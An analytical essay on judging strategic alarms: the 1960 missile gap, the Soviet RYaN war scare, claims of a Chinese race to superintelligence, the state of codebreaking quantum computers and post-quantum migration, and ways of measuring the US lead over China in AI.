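The services' figures matched their interests. The Air Force operated America's long-range bombers and its ICBMs, so a large Soviet force was an argument for buying more of both. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, and the Navy was developing missile submarines, which a strike on airfields could not destroy. The CIA had no weapons to buy, and its figures usually fell between those of the services. The August 1960 estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which in Parkinson and Potter's view supported the services' short-term interests.

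Interests better explain why the forecasts differed than why they were all too high. In February 1960, even the Army and Navy forecast 35 times too many launchers for mid-1961. The CIA was in the middle and was also inaccurate. British analysts, who had very similar raw intelligence, forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately because they started from different assumptions.

The shared error came largely from treating what the Soviet Union could build as a guide to what it would build. The February 1960 forecast, in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, ranged from the output of one missile factory to the output of two. The majority in that estimate rejected the idea of a crash programme, partly because a panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test launches by the summer of 1959 and had found only 25. But the panel still thought the Soviet Union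 might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

Considerable evidence also indicated that the launchers did not exist. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of construction on that scale. The Air Force kept a list of suspected launch sites, which it gave to the other agencies only under pressure. In April 1960 a joint group finished checking about 95 locations. It confirmed one, the known test range, and rated four others as possible.

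Most analysts discounted this because U-2s had not covered much of the country. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. He wrote that much of the direct evidence was negative and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, although the Army also had reasons to favor that conclusion.

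The Air Force's reply shows how an alarm can become impossible to disprove. By June 1961, the Air Force believed it had reasonably good evidence of missiles in at least six areas, and it suspected about 20 more. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Air Force's intelligence chief conceded that some of these might prove to be mistakes, but wrote that "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them." By that reasoning, searching a site and finding no missiles could never lower the estimate.

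Better evidence arrived within months. In August 1960 the United States recovered the first usable film from Corona, a spy satellite. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the ICBM force hardly existed. Photographs from that summer showed a few launch complexes under construction for a new missile that was not yet ready. In September the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the agencies' figure to 10–25 launchers.

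By then they had good coverage of just over half of the regions where missiles were most likely to be. That was enough to rule out a large force. A typical complex had eight launchers, so 100 launchers would have needed 12 or 13 complexes. If each had an even chance of being missed, the chance of missing all 12 was about 1 in 4,000. A single complex was harder to confirm or rule out. The Soviet Union had only one in service, at Plesetsk in the north. Analysts had listed it as a possible site by April 1960 but did not firmly identify it from satellite photographs until 1962.

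The agencies now understood why the force was so small. The first Soviet ICBM weighed about 500,000 pounds, depended on railways and used a fuel that crews could not keep in its tanks for long. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile. The Air Force still dissented, partly because it believed Moscow's aggressive foreign policy implied a substantial force.

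### RYaN and the scare of 1983

The Soviet Union had missed warnings in the past, above all of the German invasion of June 1941, and its intelligence services later overcorrected. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He ordered the KGB and military intelligence to watch for signs of a first strike. The programme was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

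Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, copied many of the instructions. He and the historian Christopher Andrew published them in *Instructions from the Centre* (1991). Officers were to count the lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings, follow the movements of senior officials and watch the blood banks. Moscow wanted to know whether the price paid to blood donors was rising, which was a clear case of mirror imaging because British donors are unpaid.

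Most of the signs had innocent explanations, such as cleaners or budget deadlines keeping windows lit. The list eventually grew to nearly 300 indicators. If each had a 5 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary peacetime week, about 15 would appear each week on average.

The reporting system made this worse. Gordievsky said he and his colleagues in London did not expect an American attack, but they had orders to report any sign of one, and reporting was safer for their careers than arguing. Moscow took the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

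The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, described the model in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). It fixed American strength at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at a score of about 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The score depended on thousands of weights that KGB officers had chosen, so it was less objective than it looked.

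The tension peaked in 1983. In March President Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced a missile defence programme. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. During the exercise, Moscow sent its stations in Western Europe a telegram that wrongly reported an alert at American bases, and some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert.

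People still disagree about how close this came to war. In May 1984 the American agencies concluded in a joint estimate that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. The advisory board thought this far too confident, and wrote in 1990 that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. A document the State Department published in 2021 supports the board on one point, because it describes Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles instead argues from Soviet-bloc archives that the leaders did not fear an attack in November 1983, and that RYaN was still being set up.

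There is good evidence that parts of the Soviet air force went on alert, but little evidence that anyone in the Politburo was thinking of striking first. Much of the best-known testimony comes from Gordievsky, who could describe the instructions that reached London but not what Andropov believed. Even on Miles's reading, though, Moscow had designed a system that was much better at finding reasons for alarm than at dismissing them.

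### Tests for an alarm

These cases suggest some questions to ask before passing an alarm on.

One check is whether the evidence shows that a rival has decided to build, or only that it could. Factories, engineers and money show capacity. A decision usually leaves other traces, such as construction sites, trained crews and cuts to competing programmes. Policymakers sometimes need to know the largest force a rival could have, and it is legitimate to give them that worst case if it is labelled as less likely than a smaller force. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief argued for including such a figure, 200 launchers, and labelled it less likely than a force half that size.

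Knowing who gains if people believe an alarm shows where to look for independent evidence, though it cannot settle whether the alarm is true. The rival may be among those who gain. Khrushchev benefited from belief in the missile gap at least as much as the US Air Force did. People who offer reassurance may also have a motive, such as wanting to cut a budget or avoid a confrontation.

Before analysts look at the evidence, they should write down what observation would prove the alarm false, and by what date. In early 1961, the Air Force might have agreed that if 100 launchers existed, photographs of half the likely area would show at least one finished complex by September. If they showed none, the Air Force would have had to lower its figure or explain why the reasoning had been wrong.

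### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Washington to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Talk of a race with China has since become common in American politics. Chinese companies are certainly competing hard in AI. Analysts need to check the separate claim that the Chinese government has made it a national goal to reach superintelligence first and is directing money, chips and people to that end.

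Some of the evidence supports the alarm. American intelligence agencies believe that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence, and his company planned to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute, finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities.

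But the institute also concludes that AGI is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and may never become one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes how limited resources and government policy push Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, but none for reaching superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that neither China nor the United States shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

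Each of these facts can be interpreted in more than one way. Wu was speaking at a conference for his own customers, and a bold goal pleases investors, so his speech is weak evidence of what the government has decided. Alibaba's three-year budget was less than Amazon's capital spending in 2025 alone. Many Chinese companies also publish their models, which makes sense for a company that is behind and wants users but would be strange in a secret race.

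China's decisions about chips are more informative, because the government had to give something up. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia AI chip made for the Chinese market. A government rushing to build superintelligence would probably have bought every useful chip it could get. Beijing seems to have accepted slower progress in the short run so that its own chip industry could grow. That is hard to reconcile with a crash programme, though it is equally consistent with a long competition and with no race at all.

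Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a race comes from the American technology industry. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, who finds the story of a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". AI companies gain from that story because they can use it to argue for lighter regulation and public money. But chip companies that want to sell to China gain from the opposite story. Rendall and his co-authors also have a stake, since they want the two countries to cooperate on safety, which is easier to argue for if China is not racing. The American government restricts chip exports but has repeatedly loosened those controls, which is odd if it believes that the race will decide who dominates the world.

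Someone who thinks China is racing should be able to list the evidence they expect to see by, say, the end of 2027. For example, the government might pool the chips of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei for a single project, or order the leading companies to stop publishing their models. Party documents might name superintelligence as a goal and attach a budget to it. If none of this happens, confidence in the claim should fall, though not to zero, because a small secret project could escape notice.

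For now, the public evidence fits a government that wants to lead in AI and is becoming more interested in AGI better than one running a crash programme to build superintelligence. This is less reassuring than the same finding about Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union could not have acquired 200 launchers without orders from its leaders, but a Chinese company might build a very powerful model by following closely behind American ones, whatever Beijing had decided. Beijing could also change its mind, and Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could lead China to start one.

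## Assessing the codebreaking quantum computer

A codebreaking quantum computer is a clearer target than superintelligence, which is hard to assess partly because nobody agrees on where the race to it ends. A machine either can or can't work out the private keys behind today's encryption, and physicists publish detailed estimates of how large it would have to be to do so.

### How Shor's algorithm breaks a public key

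Two people who want to use an ordinary cipher must first share a secret key, which is difficult if they have never met. Public-key encryption removes this need. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a private key that unlocks it. In RSA, one of the oldest schemes still in wide use, the public key contains a large number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key.

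Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so the public number is 77, and the public key also includes the exponent 7. To send the message "2", the sender calculates 2⁷ = 128, divides by 77 and sends the remainder, 51. The receiver has a private exponent, 43. Raising 51 to the 43rd power and again taking the remainder gives back 2. Anyone can factor 77 into 7 and 11 and use them to calculate the private exponent. RSA-2048 uses a 617-digit number, which no ordinary computer could factor in a useful time.

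Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, show how Peter Shor's method would factor 77:

1. Pick a number that shares no factor with 77, such as 18.
2. Multiply 18 by itself again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The remainders run 18, 16, 57 and so on, reach 1 at the 30th step and then repeat. The period is therefore 30.
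3. Take the remainder halfway through the cycle, at step 15, which is 43. Its square leaves a remainder of 1, so 43² − 1, or 42 × 44, is a multiple of 77.
4. Neither 42 nor 44 is a multiple of 77 by itself, so each must share one prime with it. The shared primes are 7 and 11, and an ordinary computer finds them at once.

Some starting numbers fail. For example, 15 has a period of 5, which is odd and so has no halfway step. At least half of the starting numbers work, so a few tries are enough.

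Finding the period is the only hard step, because for a 617-digit number the period is far too long to step through. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a huge range of exponents in one combined state, then uses interference to cancel nearly all readings except those close to a multiple of 1/30 of the range. With a range of 8,192, the machine might return 1,911, which is almost exactly 7/30 of the range. An ordinary computer can then recover the period, 30, from that reading.

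A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, which protects much web traffic, many messaging apps and Bitcoin. Its keys are usually only 256 bits long, so a smaller quantum computer can break it. Shor's algorithm does not break the conventional ciphers that encrypt messages once two computers have agreed on a key. It therefore poses little threat to a state that sends its secret keys by courier.

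### Why one reliable qubit takes hundreds

Gidney (2025) estimates in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* that breaking one RSA-2048 key takes about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit only if two others are both 1, and it is the step in the calculation that uses the most computing resources. Good qubits make about one error in every 1,000 operations, so without error correction the machine would make millions of errors.

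Engineers protect quantum information by spreading one reliable "logical" qubit over a grid of physical qubits, because quantum mechanics forbids keeping spare copies of an unknown state. They repeatedly compare neighbouring qubits, which shows where an error has occurred without revealing the information. If the physical qubits' error rate is low enough, widening the grid makes errors in the logical qubit exponentially rarer, while the number of physical qubits grows only with the square of the width.

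In Gidney's design, each active logical qubit takes 1,352 physical qubits. Idle logical qubits can be packed more tightly, at 430 each. The machine needs 1,280 idle logical qubits (550,400 physical qubits), 131 active ones (177,112) and an area for carrying out Toffoli gates (170,352), for a total of 897,864 physical qubits. Each attempt to break a key takes about 12 hours, and it takes about ten attempts on average to succeed, so breaking a key takes about five days.

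### How large a machine

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) cites a leading 2012 estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take a billion physical qubits, and presents a design that needs 20 million. A later design by Gidney needs fewer than 1 million on the same hardware assumptions: a flat grid of qubits, connections only between neighbours, and one error per 1,000 operations. He saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing those assumptions.

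The smallest designs of 2026 do change them. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) connects distant qubits, which allows a more efficient error-correcting code. *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (Webster, Peham and Lawrence Z., 2026) adapts it to superconducting chips, whose wiring cannot change after manufacture. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses single atoms that lasers hold and move. Pappalardo and colleagues use "cat" qubits, superconducting circuits that naturally resist one of the two main kinds of error. For elliptic curves, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team led by Google kept the conventional grid and found better arithmetic.

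| Design | Target | Physical qubits | Time per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | About 5 days |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days |
| Webster and colleagues, September 2026 | RSA-2048 | 120,000 | About a month |
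| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | 10 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | About an hour |

The lowest qubit estimates depend on hardware that nobody has built. The cat-qubit design assumes that a qubit will go about 100 years without one kind of error. The best average so far is 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If engineers raise that average to an hour, the RSA design needs about 45,000 qubits. Babbush and colleagues think that half a million qubits on a simple grid may be easier to build than 100,000 with complicated wiring. They may be right, but Babbush works for Google, which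 builds simple grids. Similarly, Pappalardo's company, Alice & Bob, builds cat qubits, and several of Cain's co-authors work for a company that develops atom-based quantum computers.

### The hardware today

The quantum computers described publicly so far are still far too small to break encryption. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits, as does Zuchongzhi 3.0, which the University of Science and Technology of China described a few months later. Machines that use atoms as qubits are larger. Cain and colleagues report error-corrected computation with up to 500 atoms. They also report that physicists have trapped an array of 6,100 atoms but have not yet used it to compute.

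As with missiles, the number of qubits is a poor guide to their quality. When Google widened its error-correcting grid by one step, the logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14. In December 2025 the Chinese team reported the same kind of result on a newer chip, with a factor of 1.4. At those rates, making errors a million times rarer would take about 18 steps for Google and 41 for the Chinese team, so each Chinese logical qubit would need roughly four times as many physical ones. Both teams may have better chips by now, and a secret project might too. An atom-based machine would probably fit in an ordinary laboratory building, so satellites would be much less useful for detecting one than they are for detecting AI data centres.

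Forecasts of when a codebreaking quantum computer will arrive vary widely. Some experts think it may be 10 to 20 years away, according to GAO, the auditor for the US Congress. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast of 2027 to 2033 for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. The American company QuEra promises thousands of logical qubits by 2028 or 2029, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), but companies often miss such dates.

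A simple calculation narrows the range a little. Going from 500 working atoms to 26,000 takes nearly six doublings. The number would reach 26,000 in about 2032 if it doubles every year, or about 2038 if it doubles every two years. This assumes that the qubits' quality holds as their number grows, which is the main difficulty, and that designs stop improving, though they have kept improving so far. A fair estimate might be a 10 percent chance by the end of 2030 and an even chance by 2036, though the evidence leaves both figures uncertain.

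### Whether AI has lowered the cost

AI has clearly reduced the quantum computing resources needed for the calculation in 2026. In ECDSA.Fail, a public contest that began in May, more than 100 people and their AI agents tried to improve the main component of the elliptic-curve attack. The score was the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. Contestants cut it by 86 percent in about two months, to less than half of Google's figure. The contest task was slightly easier than the one in the real attack. A version that Long and colleagues adapted to the real attack still needed about a third fewer resources than Google's, though the two teams count resources differently.

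In October Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed an elliptic-curve circuit that used about 17 times fewer resource-intensive operations than an earlier low-qubit design, but 12 percent more qubits. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* points out that other designs had already used fewer operations, but with many more qubits.

The best result for RSA comes from Beijing, where Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to redesign the whole calculation in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*. One of their circuits needs 0.98 billion Toffoli gates and 2,433 logical qubits, compared with 6.4 billion and 1,435 in Gidney's main design, so it would run much faster but need a larger machine. AI has so far done more to shorten the attack than to shrink the computer. This helps most with slow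 hardware, such as atom-based machines, but the hardware still has to be built.

These results also show how hard it is to keep a better algorithm secret. In March, Google's team withheld its circuit for fear of misuse and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that a circuit needing only the stated resources exists without seeing it. By June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) had presented an open design that needed comparable resources. The contest's organisers based their scoring on the program that Google had released to check its proof, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026).

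### Stored traffic and Mosca's inequality

An intelligence service can benefit from a codebreaking quantum computer before it has one, by copying encrypted traffic from cables and satellites now, storing it and decrypting it later. States keep secret how much of this they do, but US National Security Agency rules leaked in 2013 allowed the agency to keep encrypted messages for as long as it might need to break them.

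Storing encrypted messages to read later has worked before. During the Second World War, the US Army collected Soviet telegrams that it could not read. Soviet clerks had reused some pages of keys meant for a single use, and over several years American codebreakers exploited the mistake to read part of the traffic. In 1949, a telegram from 1944 helped them identify Klaus Fuchs as a spy at Los Alamos. He had already given away the design of the bomb, but identifying him ended his spying.

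Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, expressed the danger as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it will take to move to safe encryption, and *z* the number of years until a codebreaking quantum computer exists. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some of the data will be readable while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose data must stay secret for 15 years, migration to new encryption takes 7 years, and a codebreaking quantum computer arrives in 10 years. A message sent with the old encryption at the end of the migration, in year 7, must stay secret until year 22. The quantum computer can decrypt it from year 10, so the message is exposed for 12 years. A message sent today with the old encryption is exposed for 5 years. To avoid any exposure, the sender would have had to finish migrating 5 years ago. If the quantum computer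 takes 20 years to arrive, the last messages sent with the old encryption are still exposed for 2 years.

Migration is therefore worth starting even if the machine is probably far away. The inequality applies only to messages that someone has stored and will think worth breaking, which are a tiny fraction of all traffic. It does not apply to digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, because nobody can use a future machine to forge a signature today. Signatures only need replacing before the machine arrives.

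### Moving to new encryption

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems for which nobody knows a fast quantum method. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024 and proposed phasing out the older schemes between 2030 and 2035. Gidney did not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supported those dates because he preferred "security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

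In June 2026 an executive order brought the deadlines forward. The most important federal systems must replace their key-agreement methods by the end of 2030 and their digital-signature methods by the end of 2031, according to *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto*. For many organisations that is about five years sooner. In Mosca's example, finishing in four years instead of seven would cut the longest exposure from 12 years to nine.

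Web traffic has moved to post-quantum cryptography fastest, because a few companies control the main browsers and servers. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled already used post-quantum key agreement. Google aims to finish its migration by 2029, and the developers of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, aim to finish by the end of that year. China began work on its own post-quantum standards in early 2025.

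Digital signatures have moved to the new schemes much more slowly. The new signatures are larger, and many devices in factories, vehicles and weapons have an old verification key built in. The new schemes have also been tested less than RSA. In 2022 researchers broke one candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. For this reason, Pappalardo and colleagues recommend using old and new encryption together during the transition, so that an attacker has to break both.

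### What reading Enigma was worth

The best precedent for a secret codebreaking machine is Allied success against Enigma, the cipher machine that German forces used for much of their radio traffic in the Second World War. Polish mathematicians first broke it in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England then read a growing share of the traffic. The British called the resulting intelligence Ultra.

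Ultra's value was clearest in the Atlantic. From mid-1941 Bletchley Park could read orders to U-boats quickly enough for the navy to steer convoys around them. On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats adopted a new version of Enigma with a fourth wheel, and the British could not read their messages again until December. Sinkings rose steeply in 1942, partly because of this loss of intelligence and partly because U-boats attacked unescorted ships off the American coast.

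Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence, thought Ultra had shortened the war by at least two years and probably by four. The higher figure is hard to accept, because the United States had atomic bombs from August 1945. Good intelligence also did not guarantee victory, as in May 1941, when the defenders of Crete had the German plan for an airborne invasion from Ultra and still lost the island. German codebreakers read an Allied convoy cipher for much of the period up to June 1943, so the Allies' net advantage at sea was smaller than Bletchley Park's successes suggest.

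Britain took great care to protect the secret. Special units delivered Ultra to a small number of commanders and made sure they did not keep the papers. When decrypts revealed a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, the British often flew an aircraft within sight of it before attacking, so that the enemy would blame air reconnaissance.

Every use of the decrypts still carried some risk of exposing the source. In 1943 the US Navy used them to hunt the submarines that refuelled U-boats at remote meeting points, and the British Admiralty worried that Germany would wonder how American aircraft kept finding these submarines. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected more than once that the cipher had been broken, but his experts assured him it was safe. If they had advised him to replace it, the Allies might have lost their best source within weeks. The public did not learn of Ultra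 until 1974.

### How large the advantage would be

The owner of a secret quantum computer would face the same choice between using its intelligence and protecting it, and could break only a limited number of keys. Gidney's machine would break about 73 RSA keys a year, and the design by Babbush and colleagues would break 60 to 80 elliptic-curve keys a day. Computers set up billions of encrypted connections every day. Modern connections usually use a fresh key each time, so breaking one key often exposes only one conversation. The owner would need other intelligence to choose which conversations to decrypt. Bletchley Park likewise had to ration its machines among the many German networks, most of which changed their keys daily.

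Keys that stay in use for years are better targets. With the key that signs a company's software updates, an attacker could install spyware on millions of computers. But a forged update leaves evidence. A victim who found a validly signed update that the company never made would first suspect a stolen key. After several such cases, victims would start to suspect a quantum computer.

Stealing cryptocurrency would reveal the machine even faster. The Block reports an estimate that about 7 million bitcoins are held at addresses whose public keys anyone can see. A criminal might accept exposure for the money, but a great power would probably prefer to keep reading its rivals' messages in secret.

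Migration to quantum-resistant encryption steadily reduces the traffic a codebreaking quantum computer could read. If a rival had the machine in 2030 and kept it secret, it might read a good deal of current government and military traffic, and the comparison with Ultra would be fair. By 2036, if the American deadlines hold, it would mostly be reading old messages and messages from organisations that had been slow to migrate. Old messages can still reveal weapon designs or the names of agents, but they rarely help to win a battle.

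A country would therefore gain the "extraordinary advantage" that American intelligence agencies foresaw in their 2026 threat assessment only if it built the machine early, kept it secret and had an unprepared rival. Even then, the information it gained would change the balance of strength only if its forces could act on it. Announcing the machine would cause great alarm but probably bring a smaller advantage, because everyone else would rush to finish migrating. The agencies also had in mind other uses of quantum computers, such as processing national security information faster. These might be valuable, but there is much less evidence of how large the benefit would be.

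### Submarines and stealth aircraft

Quantum sensors use atoms or light to measure very small effects, and some reports suggest they could expose submarines and stealth aircraft. A submarine slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive would detect it only ten times as far away. Aircraft with today's magnetic detectors have to pass within roughly a kilometre of a submarine. The more sensitive detector would extend that range to about ten kilometres, which is still small compared with an ocean, and magnetic noise from waves and rocks would probably reduce it further.

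The case for quantum radar is weaker. In 2016 a Chinese state-owned company said it had used quantum radar to detect a target 100 kilometres away. In theory, the best-known method can improve the signal by at most a factor of four, and only when the signal is extremely faint. Because radar range grows with the fourth root of the signal, a fourfold improvement would extend the range by about 41 percent. In 2019 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that quantum radar would not give the United States a better capability. It was more hopeful about quantum sensors for navigation without satellites, which would help submarines stay hidden.

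## Measuring a lead in advanced AI

Advanced AI has no single unit of measurement such as the qubit, so analysts have to estimate the American lead over China indirectly. They count chips, compare test scores, measure how many months Chinese models take to match American ones, and estimate how long a task each side's models can complete. In 2026 these methods gave results ranging from near parity to a sixteenfold American advantage.

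### Computing power and chips

Companies train and run AI models on specialized chips, so the supply of chips limits what they can build. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven to one. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at about 16 to one. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, also gives about 16 to one, but for computing power for training models, which may explain much of the difference from the seven to one estimate.

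A chip's location is also a poor guide to who uses it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their computing power from data centres abroad. The rented share rises to a third for training the most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100 chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the rented share at nearly a quarter and smuggled chips at another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. By the institute's figures, a count of the chips that China makes or legally imports would miss more than two-fifths of its computing power.

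Production figures mislead for the same reason. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips by the power of each and finds that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Both figures describe China's own chip industry well, but they are a weaker guide to its best models, because several of those seem to have been trained on rented or smuggled Nvidia chips.

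Computing power does not turn into better models at a fixed rate. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculates that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should put American models about 13 months ahead. The institute measures a lead of half that, and attributes the difference to Chinese companies training their models on the outputs of American ones.

Totals for electricity and talent are even worse guides. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that spare power is of little use to a company without enough chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, although people often cite prominent researchers who have returned to China.

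### Test scores

*US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (Caixin Global, April 2026) reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Heffernan gives the ratings as 1,503 and 1,464. Arena ratings work like chess ratings, so a gap of 39 points means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Expressing the gap as a percentage of the ratings is meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6 percent without changing how often voters are predicted to prefer each model.

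LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, scores models out of 100, so percentage gaps make more sense there. In October Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap between US and Chinese models on LiveBench had fallen to 3 percent from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's scored 81.1. But scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, which may explain some of the narrowing.

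The same difference in ability between two AI models can look small on an easy test and large on a hard one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates each model's ability from which tasks it solves, on a scale where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving any given task by ten. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. V4 Pro should therefore succeed about 88 percent of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99 percent of the time, but only about 7 percent of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

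On one public set of mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 97. On a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 and V4 Pro 44. Keeping a test private reduces the risk that a model's training data included the questions. In the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. In tests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had committed to before it saw the results, V4 Pro resembled an American model released eight months earlier.

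### The delay in months

Asking how long ago the United States had an equally good model avoids the arbitrary scales, but the answer depends on the method used, because companies release models in steps. Suppose an American company releases a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 106 in December. The Chinese model is 11 months behind if analysts count from the January model, which it has passed, and five months behind if they count from the July model, which it has not reached. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 106 in April, which makes the delay a little over seven months. scaling01 describes all three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers fitting a smooth line, which seems right, since the other two depend heavily on release dates.

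The most widely used scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many tests. On this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American one from the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute has compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports. Barry makes the same comparison in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

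| Who measured it | When | What they compared | Chinese or open models' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | General capability | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 months |
| AI Security Institute, in The Decoder | July 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 4–7 months |
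| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
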